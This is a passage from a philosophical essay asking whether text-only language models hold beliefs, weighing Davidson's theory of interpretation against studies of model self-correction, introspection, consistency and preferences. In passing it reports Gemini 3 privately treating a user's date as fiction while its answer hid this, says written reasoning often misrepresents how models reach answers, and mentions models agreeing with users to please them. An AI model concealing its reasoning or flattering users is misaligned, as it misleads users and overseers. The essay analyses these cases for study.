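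Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. When he turned it on, the model searched the internet and, in his words, "had a shocking realization" that he had been right. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the training data ended in 2024, and the model expressed astonishment and apologised after its search.

Of all the examples here, this one looks most like Davidson's coin. The model asserted something about the actual world, defended it, encountered contrary evidence, and then said it had been mistaken. Gemini 3 is not a text-only model, since it accepts images, but the images did not change its answer. The evidence that did came from a search tool, which returns its results as text. A text-only model with such a tool could have had the same conversation.

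The reason the search convinced the model when Karpathy could not is less clear. He had supplied all the earlier evidence himself, and someone who suspects a hoax may reasonably want to check independently. If the model gave more weight to the search results because he couldn't easily have forged them, it was weighing evidence rather well. But its training may just have taught it to accept anything labelled as a search result. Karpathy's anecdote covers only one conversation, with no second run to test these explanations, for example by having the search tool return false results about the date.

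Other users' experiences make the apology look less impressive. When Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit some of her work, the summary of its reasoning included a decision to "treat this as a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". Its answer contained ordinary editing suggestions and no hint of this. Another user found that it sometimes doubted web search results too. So a model can write as though it has accepted a correction while its reasoning still treats the correction as false. Karpathy's Gemini may have done this when it apologised.

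Yet Blair's example also counts against the idea that models merely comply. A system that only followed the user's lead would have no need to label the date as fiction. Gemini seems to have distinguished what it would go along with from what it treated as true, although it did so in defending a mistake. A creature that could be surprised would need some such distinction.

### "Wait, let me reconsider"

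Gemini's astonishment and apology consisted of words, and the internet is full of people expressing astonishment and apologising. A sceptic can say that a model has learned where such phrases usually go, and that "I was wrong" in its answer is only a convention, like "Sincerely" at the end of a bank's letter.

Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reports two answers from January 2026 that illustrate the difficulty. A reporter asked several systems whether 2027 was next year. ChatGPT said no, then wrote "Wait — sorry" and gave the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also said no, worked out from the current date that next year would be 2027, and then reconsidered. The reporter had not objected to either answer, so the corrections were not a response to pressure. Each model's input included its own initial "no", so it could detect that the rest of its answer contradicted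 it. Claude's correction was accurate, but it also told the reporter that he or she was "right to question this", which did not fit the conversation because the reporter had only asked whether 2027 was next year.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million written chains of reasoning for moments like these. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and had another language model mark where the reasoning changed direction, often after a phrase such as "Wait". Such shifts occurred in about 6.3 per cent of the chains, and the answers that followed were typically less accurate than the rest. This fits the sceptic's view, though people also stop and start again more often when a problem is too hard for them.

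When the model's first attempt at a mathematics problem was uncertain, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro added a sentence telling it to reconsider, and accuracy on the set of problems rose by 8.4 percentage points. The sentence led the model to work on the problem again, but the experimenters added it without knowing whether the model had made a mistake. Such a sentence can prompt a search for mistakes equally well whoever writes it, so its appearance in a model's reasoning is poor evidence that the model has already found a mistake.

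The sceptic's point is a good reason not to rely on phrases, but it doesn't show that the phrases reflect nothing in the model. People also learn from others when to say "I was wrong". Their words count as evidence because other changes accompany them, such as looking somewhere else for the coin. Researchers can check for such changes in a model too. Sonnet's new calculations measurably affected whether its answers were right, and the scoring didn't count expressions of regret. Researchers can also test whether a model's words depend on anything inside it.

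### A word the model didn't choose

Lindsey (2026) reports an experiment of this kind in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025. Lindsey showed a Claude model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation in place of its answer, and asked the model whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually said it was an accident.

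The model could have given this answer just from the text of the conversation, where "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. To test this, Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that occurs when the model is about to talk about bread. He then reran the conversation and added this pattern while the model was processing the original sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. With the pattern added, the model tended to answer that the word was intentional, and it gave a made-up reason why bread had come to mind.

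The text of the conversation was the same both times, so rereading it can't explain the difference. Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for some other word did not have this effect, so the disturbance alone wasn't responsible. Adding the pattern for "bread" after the word had appeared, when the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word, didn't have the effect either. He also tested whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the added activity had overwritten what it read. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in the other models.

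So when the model says "That was an accident", it is relying at least partly on some trace of what it was going to say, and such remarks need not be stock phrases. The experiment is also a better test than asking a model to report its earlier claim, because copying from the conversation would give the wrong result here. Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable and says that failures of introspection remain the norm. In another of his experiments, Opus 4.1 detected a planted concept only about 20 per cent of the time, even when he planted it at the best place and strength.

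When people hear themselves say something odd, their surprise naturally leads them to say "I didn't mean that". In the model, the internal signal that registers unlikely words seems to be largely separate from the mechanism that leads it to disown "bread", even though both respond to text that the model would not have written. When G. and Lindsey tested whether models could report that someone else had written part of their answer, they found that the report came from a different mechanism, which operated only when the model was about to answer the question.

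Disowning a word is also different from admitting an error. Someone who says "Tuesday" when she means "Thursday" has misspoken, but she wasn't wrong about the day. Lindsey's model compared a word with its own plan, whereas the man with the empty pocket compares a belief with the world. Experimenters could adapt the technique to test for that second kind of comparison. They would let a model say that the coin is in the pocket, tell it that the pocket is empty, and ask whether it had been wrong or had only been guessing. They would then repeat the conversation after altering the earlier activity that represented the coin's location. If the model's admission changed with that activity while the text stayed the same, the admission would depend on what the model had represented internally, and not just on what it had written.

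## Can an interpreter find beliefs in a system that only produces sentences?

In Malcolm's example, a dog barks at an oak while the cat it was chasing sits in a maple. Most people who saw this would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson supposes that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight and the one the cat climbed the last time the dog chased it. He asks whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree, or that it went up the same tree as last time. He finds it hard to make sense of these questions, because the dog would bark at the same tree whatever the answers were.

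The questions do make sense about a person. A neighbour who thinks the cat is up the oak may believe that some other tree is the oldest, and she can say so. Davidson also thinks the dog couldn't have a belief about a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn, and nothing the dog does shows that it has these general beliefs.

This objection is about evidence and is weaker than his argument from the concept of belief. Ludwig's comparison with temperature scales already partly answers it, since several descriptions might fit the dog's state equally well. Roskies adds that even if beliefs and sentences are both very fine-grained, it doesn't follow that beliefs require sentences, because something else might be as fine-grained. But it is still hard to say exactly what the dog believes.

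### The neighbour's ladder

Unlike the dog, a text-only language model produces sentences but no other behavior. Suppose a user writes that the cat is up the oak, then asks whether it is up the oldest tree. The model can answer that it doesn't know, because she hasn't said how old the oak is. It can explain why the dog might believe one and not the other, and it can state many general truths about trees. So Davidson can't object, as he does with the dog, that nothing the model produces distinguishes the oak from the oldest tree or gives any sign of the surrounding beliefs.

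The dog, however, ran to the oak, which is evidence that it wanted the cat and took the cat to be in that direction. The neighbour says "The cat is up the oak" and then leans her ladder against the oak, so she provides evidence through both speech and action. If she said it while carrying the ladder to the maple, we would suspect that she was lying, or that she used "oak" to mean maple. A text-only model doesn't act outside of text, so an interpreter can check its use of "oak" only against more of its sentences. Those might fit together simply because the model is good at continuing a text in which the cat is up the oak.

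### Answers that change with the question

Smith's interpreter began with the sentences he held true and tested her guesses about them on other days. This could work only if Smith himself held the sentences true and continued to do so. An actor who says "It is raining" on a dry stage tells her nothing about what he believes. Similarly, a model that writes a speech for a flat-earther at a user's request gives no evidence that it thinks the earth is flat. Cases are harder when a model's answer changes without anyone asking it to pretend.

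A slight change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, as Nguyen and Salim found when they varied the verb in their questions about users' beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein say this instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires.

Some changes in a model's behavior don't count as instability. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2024 experiment on the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An older version of ChatGPT made more generous offers after playing the responder, while GPT-4's offers stayed the same. But GPT-4 asked for less as the responder after playing the proposer. People's attitudes also change when they have seen a deal from the other side, so an interpreter could make sense of these changes, but not of an offer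 that depended on whether the instructions said "divide" or "split". Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how stable models' strategies are when the prompt changes.

One of the two defenses they suggest against the charge of instability is that each conversation may produce a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. A chess player in one conversation then needn't care about poetry just because a poet in another does. This is fairly plausible for goals, but much less so for facts. If a model dates a treaty to 1648 in one conversation and 1658 in another because the user phrased the question differently, we could say that two agents each had a firm belief. But we could say that whatever the answers were, so it doesn't explain them.

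Alternatively, a model may have one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. People do this too. But if this is what models do, an interpreter can't assume a model holds its own sentences true, and she has to find out what it believes some other way.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, considers each question separately. If a model gives the same answer however anyone asks, that suggests it has a belief, whether true or false. If the answer depends on the prompt, he compares the model to people who have no definite belief on the matter, a state that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". This seems better than a single verdict on all of a model's answers. An interpreter could attribute a belief about the capital of France and postpone judgment on the treaty, provided that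 the model had enough stable answers to give each other content.

Stable answers also have to fit together. Chalmers discusses a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered GPT-J, a language model that is now old, so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone with that false belief would. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". This inconsistency is much like the one in Davidson's example of Tahiti and Honolulu. Because the researchers imposed the change from outside, the experiment is weak evidence about how well a current model's ordinary answers fit together, but it shows why an interpreter should test a fact in both directions.

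### Should a model be consistent?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether a model that contradicts itself is irrational. It is irrational for a person to believe both that Paris is in France and that it isn't. They call a toaster arational rather than irrational, because no requirement of consistency applies to it.

They argue that a model is also arational if engineers have trained it only to predict text. Falsity alone makes a belief defective, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef at a French restaurant. The internal states of a purely predictive model work properly if they help it predict text, even if they represent the world inaccurately. People's writing is full of contradictions, so a model that reproduces them may be doing what its training shaped it to do. Humans, by contrast, learn from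 a world that contains no contradictions.

Later training can change this. If raters reward truthful answers, then truth becomes part of what the model's states are for, and those states can be beliefs. The model's beliefs ought then to be consistent, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the objection that raters reward what they believe to be true. They also think that training on text people selected for its truth might have the same effect as rewarding truthful answers.

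They extend the requirement to credences, or degrees of belief. To measure a model's credence in p, they consider its possible replies to "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, and call the total as(p). The total for all the replies that disagree is ds(p). Then

credence in p = as(p) ÷ (as(p) + ds(p)).

If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to agreeing, 0.2 to disagreeing and 0.2 to avoiding the question, its credence is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75.

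If a model's credences are meant to be accurate, they should follow the rules of probability. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in p and also 0.7 in not-p. We can measure its inaccuracy by taking the distance of each credence from the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one), squaring the distances and adding them. Whichever claim is true, the total is 0.3² + 0.7², or 0.58. If both credences were 0.5, the total would be only 0.5, so the model would be more accurate whether or not p is true. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are alternatives that are more accurate whatever the truth is.

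Even so, a chatbot's self-contradictions are hard to interpret. The chatbot may have failed to be as consistent as truth requires, or it may have successfully learned from inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues propose to tell these explanations apart by training a model from scratch on text whose consistency they control.

Davidson would be less concerned about the cause, because he treats consistency as a condition for interpreting anyone. An interpreter can treat a model's occasional contradictions as mistakes, as she does with people, but if the model contradicted itself on everything, knowing how it was trained wouldn't help her.

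He would object more strongly to the measure of credence. Anyone who uses it must already know what the model means by "yes" and p, and must assume that the model is answering sincerely. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their method won't work for a model that has learned to lie.

### From preferences to beliefs

In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (1980), Davidson tried to show how an interpreter could work out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together, from evidence that presupposes none of them. By then he thought that she needs to know how strongly the speaker believes each sentence, as well as which sentences he holds true, because much of what his words mean depends on which sentences he counts as evidence for which others. She also can't tell that he holds a sentence true without assuming a good deal about what he wants. For example, a speaker who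 says "It is raining" to stop a guest from leaving may not believe it.

Davidson used as evidence a speaker's preference for one sentence rather than another to be true. An interpreter can notice such a preference without knowing what either sentence means. Ramsey had used bets to separate belief from desire, but an interpreter can't tell that a sentence describes a bet until she understands much of the language. Davidson therefore adapted a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey that makes no direct use of bets. Jeffrey's theory concerns preferences among propositions, which Davidson replaced with uninterpreted sentences.

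In this theory, the desirability of a sentence is how much the speaker values its being true. When a sentence could be true in several ways, its desirability is the average of theirs, weighted by how probable he thinks each one is. "S or not-S" is true either because S is true or because not-S is. So

des(S or not-S) = prob(S) × des(S) + prob(not-S) × des(not-S).

"S or not-S" is certain to be true, and nobody cares whether a certainty is true, so Davidson follows Jeffrey in setting its desirability at 0. The two probabilities add up to 1, and rearranging gives

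prob(S) = 1 ÷ (1 − des(S)/des(not-S)).

Suppose S is the sentence "A parcel will arrive today." If S has a desirability of 2 and not-S has a desirability of −1, the probability of S is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or one third. Putting this back into the first equation gives ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × (−1) = 0, as required.

Someone's preferences can reveal how likely he thinks an event is, because desirability here measures how good a piece of news would be compared with what he already expects. If he is almost sure that the parcel will arrive, hearing that it has arrived is only slightly better than he expected, while hearing that it hasn't is much worse. In the example, the good news is twice as far above his expectations as the bad news is below them, so he must think the good news is half as likely as the bad.

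The formula makes sense only if one of the two sentences is better than a certainty and the other is worse. With desirabilities of 2 and 1, it would give a probability of −1. Davidson uses this restriction to identify the speaker's first word. Suppose the speaker often joins two sentences with the unknown word "blick". If "blick" means "not both", then "S blick S" means not-S, so S and "S blick S" can't both be better than a certainty, or both worse. The interpreter can express the certainty with "blick" as well, so she can test the whole pattern without understanding any other word. Davidson argues that if the pattern holds for all sentences, and the speaker isn't indifferent to everything, "blick" must mean "not both". She can then use it to define "not", "and", "or" and "if".

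Once she has these words, Jeffrey's method gives her the probabilities and desirabilities of all the speaker's sentences, with some indeterminacy, which Davidson compares to the indeterminacy in interpreting a speaker's words. She still has to observe what causes the speaker's attitudes to find out what the sentences are about. If he gives "The coffee is ready" a high probability when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't, she can form a tentative hypothesis about what it means. Davidson wanted to show that it is possible in principle to discover beliefs, desires and meanings together. He didn't think that people actually come to understand each other this way.

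### Which would you prefer?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models pairs of described outcomes, asked which they preferred, and fitted a scale of values to the choices. They reported that more capable models made choices that fitted such a scale better. Choosing between sentences requires no body, so it seems that even a text-only model could provide this kind of evidence.

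This isn't yet Davidson's kind of evidence, because the researchers assume that the descriptions mean to the model what they mean in English. *A Unified Theory* makes the same complaint about ordinary experiments on human decisions. Researchers could drop the assumption by asking about outcomes, their negations, and certainties, then checking whether the choices follow the pattern expected if a connective means "not both". If a model preferred both "The parcel arrives" and "The parcel does not arrive" to "The parcel arrives or it does not", no probability would fit its preferences. Even if a model passed, Davidson's last step would be missing, because the coffee can't affect a text-only model's choices unless somebody types that it is ready.

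A forced choice also makes an indifferent model appear to have a preference, because it has to name one of the two outcomes. Its choice may depend on the order or wording of the options. Researchers can detect a habit of naming the first option by swapping the order. Swapping doesn't reveal a habit of naming whatever people would approve of, because that habit would produce the same choice in both orders and a very consistent preference scale.

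When the man in Davidson's example takes the apple, he gets an apple, but a model that chooses a cure for malaria over a sum of money gets neither. Its answer is another sentence for an interpreter to make sense of. Choices that fit a consistent scale do show a pattern, but the pattern could reflect either what the model wants or what people who write about malaria and money tend to value.

### Lu's office hours

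Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs that the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Some philosophers would say that once attributing beliefs to a system explains a pattern in its behaviour well, there is nothing further to discover. Davidson held a demanding version of interpretationism, which also requires a believer to have the concept of belief and the right kind of history.

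Lederman and Mahowald discuss a simpler version of this view, on which we should attribute beliefs to a system if doing so is easy and gives accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy, but it predicts almost nothing. Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. When asked about Lu, the model generates text saying that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Nobody could easily predict this from the model's billions of numbers, but it is easy to predict if we assume the model believes that Lu is a professor and knows what professors do.

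False statements can also fit the explanation. If the model produces the groundless claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will also produce the claim that Lu has an office in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald grant that the explanation would fail if the model's statements contradicted each other on every topic. They add that beliefs in this sense needn't involve consciousness, and suggest only that interpretationists may already have a case for attributing such beliefs to models.

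However, the model could give the same answers if it were only supposing what it was told. A novelist who invents a professor called Lu will also give Lu office hours, and will put the office in Cambridge if Lu teaches at Harvard. She supposes these things without believing them. So the answers about Lu show that the model has taken in what it was told, but not whether it believes it. An interpreter needs a case in which believing and supposing would lead to different answers, such as when the user ends the story and asks for the facts. Gemini's private note that it would treat the date as fictional suggests that models can make some distinction of this kind.

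Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether a model represents the world and whether it has the dispositions to act that belief requires, two questions that the example of Lu combines. They argue that models have internal states that represent the world, because these states carry information about it, affect the models' output, and meet three other conditions that philosophers have proposed. But a belief must also combine with desires to produce action. They quote Robert Stalnaker, who said that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. They consider it an open question whether models have such dispositions.

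Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the objection that a system that only produces text can't act at all. They say we can imagine a human being whose every action takes place in text, and that nothing would prevent such a person from having beliefs and desires. That seems right, but anyone we imagine this way already has wants that didn't come from text, such as wanting to eat or to be left alone.

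Goldstein and Levinstein find better evidence in coding agents, which use language models to write, test and correct programs over many steps, often following a plan they have written. It is natural to say that such an agent believes one file has a fault and wants the tests to pass. But its goal comes from the user's instructions, and it normally begins each session with no memory of the last. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that training leaves models with shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt.

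Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think this is much too cautious. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They then argue that understanding and answering belong to a network of connected abilities, so anything that does them also has beliefs, desires and intentions. Davidson would accept much of that inference, since he too thought that nobody can speak in the full sense without beliefs, but he would question the initial observations. If "answers" means only that apt words appear, a timetable computer answers questions too. If it means what people do when they answer, then saying that ChatGPT answers already assumes that it has beliefs, which is what the argument is supposed to show.

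Cappelen and Dever are more convincing about mistakes. They call it a fallacy to infer from a system's poor performance that it has no mind. Children invent facts, give irrelevant answers and walk away in the middle of a conversation, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs. So one bizarre answer is little evidence that a model has no beliefs. If its answers keep changing, though, an interpreter may have no reason to attribute one belief rather than its opposite. With children, an interpreter can also consider what they do, such as running to the door when they say that Grandma is here.

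### Looking inside

A language model's internal workings might give an interpreter the evidence that its sentences alone can't. Davidson's interpreter may use only what speakers do and the circumstances in which they do it. Chalmers contrasts this approach with a version of radical interpretation that the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1974. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including facts about his brain, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody knows this much about a person, but researchers with access to a language model can record every number it computes.

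Chalmers proposes that researchers use these records to build a "thought logging" system, which would list a model's attitudes as they occur. For a model playing chess, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Researchers are far from being able to do this. They have used probes to detect what a character in a story believes, but they have to train these probes for particular claims whose truth they already know. Another method finds millions of features inside a model, including one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, but listing a model's concepts doesn't identify its beliefs, since "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans" involve the same two concepts. A model's written reasoning is in whole sentences, but it often misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

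For Davidson, the main difficulty would be that someone has to interpret the internal states too. Researchers identify the bridge feature by looking at the text and pictures that activate it, so they must already know what those represent. Chalmers allows that what a state represents may depend on the system's surroundings as well as its internal workings. Cappelen and Dever go further and deny that this kind of research can help us discover models' mental states.

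Internal evidence could still help an interpreter choose between explanations that fit the same sentences. Suppose a user gives the wrong date for a treaty and a model tells her it is correct. The model may have the date wrong itself, or it may have the right date and be trying to please her. Researchers could study its answers in many other conversations to find internal activity that normally accompanies the right date, then check whether that activity occurs here. Davidson could accept this as an extension of his method, but he could not accept that two speakers with the same history, who would say and do the same things in every situation, might mean different things because of some hidden difference inside them.

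### Does a model say things for a reason?

An interpreter explains what Smith says as something he does for a reason. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, Davidson gives the example of a man who trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge. He gets off, goes back and returns the branch to the path. The outcome is absurd, but every step makes sense given what he wanted and believed at the time. Davidson holds that something a person does counts as an action only if it has an explanation of this kind.

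Chalmers says that producing utterances is the main form of action for a pure language model. Suppose a traveller asks when a flight leaves, and the model gives "8:30" a probability of 0.6 and "9:30" a probability of 0.4. If the program that selects tokens happens to pick "9:30", nothing the model believed or wanted explains why it wrote that instead of "8:30". At most, its beliefs and desires could explain the probabilities. This difficulty hardly matters when one answer has nearly all the probability, as in many simple questions of fact.

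An interpreter can test whether a model has something like a reason for what it says by changing the goal it is given. Suppose she asks it to play an airline clerk and doesn't tell it the departure time. As a helpful clerk, it says the flight leaves at 8:30. As a clerk who wants the traveller to miss his flight, it says 9:30, and as one who wants him to wait at the airport longer than necessary, it says 7:30. We would expect these three answers from someone who believed the flight left at 8:30 and had a different aim each time. But because the answers contradict each other, a count of inconsistencies would make the model look unstable. Ramsey and Davidson used patterns like this to separate what people believe from what they want.

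The novelist could produce the same three answers by imagining three clerks, but would need a time for all three to rely on, and the interpreter did not supply one here. If the model kept giving 8:30 under many different aims and wordings, and also when nobody had asked it to play a part, she would have good reason to say that it held "The flight leaves at 8:30" true. She has less reason to say that the model wants anything, because she set each of the aims herself. A human clerk would also have her own aims, and might refuse to mislead a traveller. Models sometimes refuse too, so the user's instructions are not the only influence on what they write. But if Millière is right that these tendencies are shallow, a slightly different request might be enough to get the model to comply.
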